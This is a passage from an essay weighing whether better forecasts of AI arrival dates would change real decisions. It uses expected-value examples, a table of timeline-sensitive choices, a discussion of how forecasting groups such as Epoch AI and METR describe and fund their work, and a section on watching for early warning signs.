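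Real forecasts are much less reliable. Suppose a study has a 70% chance of being right, whether AI will arrive early or late. If it points to early arrival, her probability of early arrival should rise from 30% to 50%, and she should switch to S. If it points to late arrival, that probability should fall to about 16%, and she should keep L. The study raises the expected value from 5.1 to about 5.7, less than a third of the gain from perfect knowledge. If Plan R is available, the study adds no value, because S is better than R only if she is more than 80% sure that AI will arrive early.

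Brundage's and Elmore's advice depends on plans like R being common. R is unusually good because it does nearly as well as the specialized plan in the early case and equally well in the late one. If R yielded only 6 in the early case and 5 in the late one, it would still be the best choice without further information, with an expected value of 5.3, but knowing for certain which case holds would be worth 1.9. So even people who accept that a robust plan is best for now can have good reason to seek a better forecast.

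The same method can test the argument from correlation. Suppose S yields 10 if takeoff is fast and 2 if it is slow, while L yields 3 if it is fast and 6 if it is slow. Suppose also that the date has no other effect. The chance of early arrival is still 30%.

| Chance of fast takeoff if AI is early / late | Value of knowing the date | Value of knowing the takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 0.5 | 2.3 |
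| 60% / 40% | 0 | 2.2 |

In the second row, the date is correlated with takeoff speed, but learning the date wouldn't change the decision, because S is better in both cases. In the first row, the date is worth studying if it is much easier to forecast than takeoff speed. That is plausible, since forecasters have years of data on AI progress but little on how fast AI improves once it does most of the research.

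### Whose decisions a better forecast could change

A reader who disagreed with Elmore listed several decisions that depend on AI timelines, including which US administration to try to influence, whether to go to graduate school, when philanthropists should spend, and how much to study today's models.

| Decision | What would change it | Could a better forecast help? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to campaign for incident reporting | Hardly any plausible date | Very little |
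| Whether a 16-year-old should finish school | Near certainty that AI will arrive within a few years | Very little |
| Whether a policy worker should start a two-year degree | The share of important decisions that falls before 2029 rising from 15% to above 18% | Yes, if her leverage doesn't vary much |
| Whether a donor should invest for another year at a 7% return | A yearly chance of arrival above about 6.5% | Yes |

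The degree figure comes from Levin's example in Multiplier, with the share for 2029–2036 kept at 45%. With Levin's leverage weights, the degree is so much worse than working that a small change in the forecast wouldn't change which option is better.

The donor has the most to gain from a better forecast. Ord's forecast puts the yearly chance below that 6.5% threshold and Greenblatt's, made before METR's November report, puts it well above, so the donor's decision depends on which is closer to the truth. A large donor could easily justify paying for research that had a good chance of settling that question. As in Cook's 2022 model, a small change in the forecast would be worth much less to her.

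It is less clear that research can narrow the range, and Ord doubts that it will in time. AI systems have repeatedly gone from doing badly on a benchmark to getting nearly everything right, but nobody knows how many more benchmarks they must master before they are transformative. Even if METR's trend in task length continued exactly, people wouldn't know what task length corresponds to AGI.

One of Brundage's readers, who had worked on machine learning since the late 1980s, recalled that researchers back then vaguely expected AGI by about 2020. To him, it still seemed 15 to 30 years away in 2022. He doubted that anyone had learned enough in the meantime to justify a big change in timelines.

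A more hopeful example comes from the last few months, when METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts to much earlier dates. METR had measured what was already happening at the company, and the forecasters had models ready to interpret the result. One commenter thinks most of the value of timeline research comes from this preparation, because someone who builds a model in advance knows which facts to watch for and can update quickly when they arrive. On that view, a forecasting group can be useful even if its current median is wrong.

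### What forecasting organizations say they are for

Epoch AI originally emphasized timelines more than it does now. *Announcing Epoch* described plans to collect data on machine learning trends and build models to predict "when and how fast AI will be developed". In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director described the mission more broadly as understanding where AI is heading, sharing that knowledge publicly and informing important decisions. Epoch AI's current mission statement, *Making sense of AI*, covers the causes, progress and effects of AI and stresses neutrality.

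Epoch AI's director makes a case for its work that doesn't depend on predicting a date. By default, the director argues, a few people close to the technology have most of the information about AI, while officials, journalists and outside researchers get only part of it, and get it late. Epoch AI has studied trends in computing power for ARIA, a British government research agency, and AI models of biological sequences for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Those studies could be useful to people with very different timelines.

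The AI Futures Project publishes timeline forecasts, but much of *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* is about racing, alignment and international agreements. METR mainly measures what AI can do now. Counting all of both groups' work as timeline research would exaggerate how much effort goes into predicting dates.

The sums are still fairly large. Epoch AI (2026) reported raising more than $10 million in 2025. Its *Support us* page lists a further $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support, and $2.7 million that March for a public tracker of data centers. One commenter guessed that the AI safety field spends $500 million or more a year. The October grant would be less than 5% of that, even if Epoch AI spent it all in one year. The time that thousands of other people spend following the debate may well be worth more than Epoch AI's funding.

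The effect of forecasts on decisions is hard to trace. *Powerful Predictions*, a survey of AI forecasting and its uses, found that explicit, well-researched forecasts don't appear to be the norm in policy work, though policymakers may use them without saying so. Google DeepMind's safety framework didn't seem to include forecasting explicitly, and OpenAI's mentioned it only in passing. The survey also cites Epoch AI's report of having supported Britain's science and technology department and the European Commission's research center in 2023. That shows governments wanted Epoch AI's advice, but not that the advice changed their decisions.

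Brundage said he would change his mind if he saw several past cases where timeline work had led people to make sensible changes to their plans that the basic evidence for taking AGI seriously couldn't have justified. Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a major priority in 2016 only partly meets this test. Karnofsky's rough estimate of the chance of early arrival raised AI's priority, but he didn't need a precise median.

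### Watching for warning signs

A funder could also pay for work to detect early signs that AI is about to arrive, instead of better forecasts of the date. Suppose the funder with Plans S and L starts on L, and after a year gets a completely reliable sign if AI is coming early. Switching to S then yields 7, instead of the 10 from starting on S. Her expected value is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.3, a gain of 1.2 over L alone and about twice the gain from the study that was right 70% of the time. But if the sign comes so late that switching yields only 4, she gains just 0.3, and the less reliable study done today would be worth more.

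Signs that advanced AI is close are most useful to people who can change direction quickly. A company can move computing power to safety research within weeks, and a campaigner can bring forward a draft law. But a theorist whose work takes ten years needs some idea of when advanced AI will arrive before she starts.

Takeoff speed also affects whether signs of very short timelines will come in time to act on. The writer who thinks medians matter little recommends mostly not arguing about dates until very short timelines look likely (for example, a more than 25% chance of arrival within two years), and then trying hard to persuade people. But if a single discovery could cause a very fast takeoff, the probability might not rise that high until it was too late. In that case, campaigners would do better to argue now that AI could arrive suddenly.

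Some readers of Brundage's essay wanted forecasts of more specific things, such as AI companies' future share of the economy or AI's future importance in politics. The veteran of 1980s machine learning asked when cheap drone swarms will be able to assassinate heads of state, and when fake videos will be so good that soldiers can't trust orders from their commanders. A military planner could do more with an answer to the second question than with a date for AGI, because she would know which communication systems to replace.

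The most useful measurements could help with both forecasting and planning. If the outside evaluators at Anthropic regularly published how much AI was speeding up the company's research, forecasters could update their timelines, and funders could decide in advance what level would make them change plans. Neither group can do this reliably while the company redacts the best evidence.
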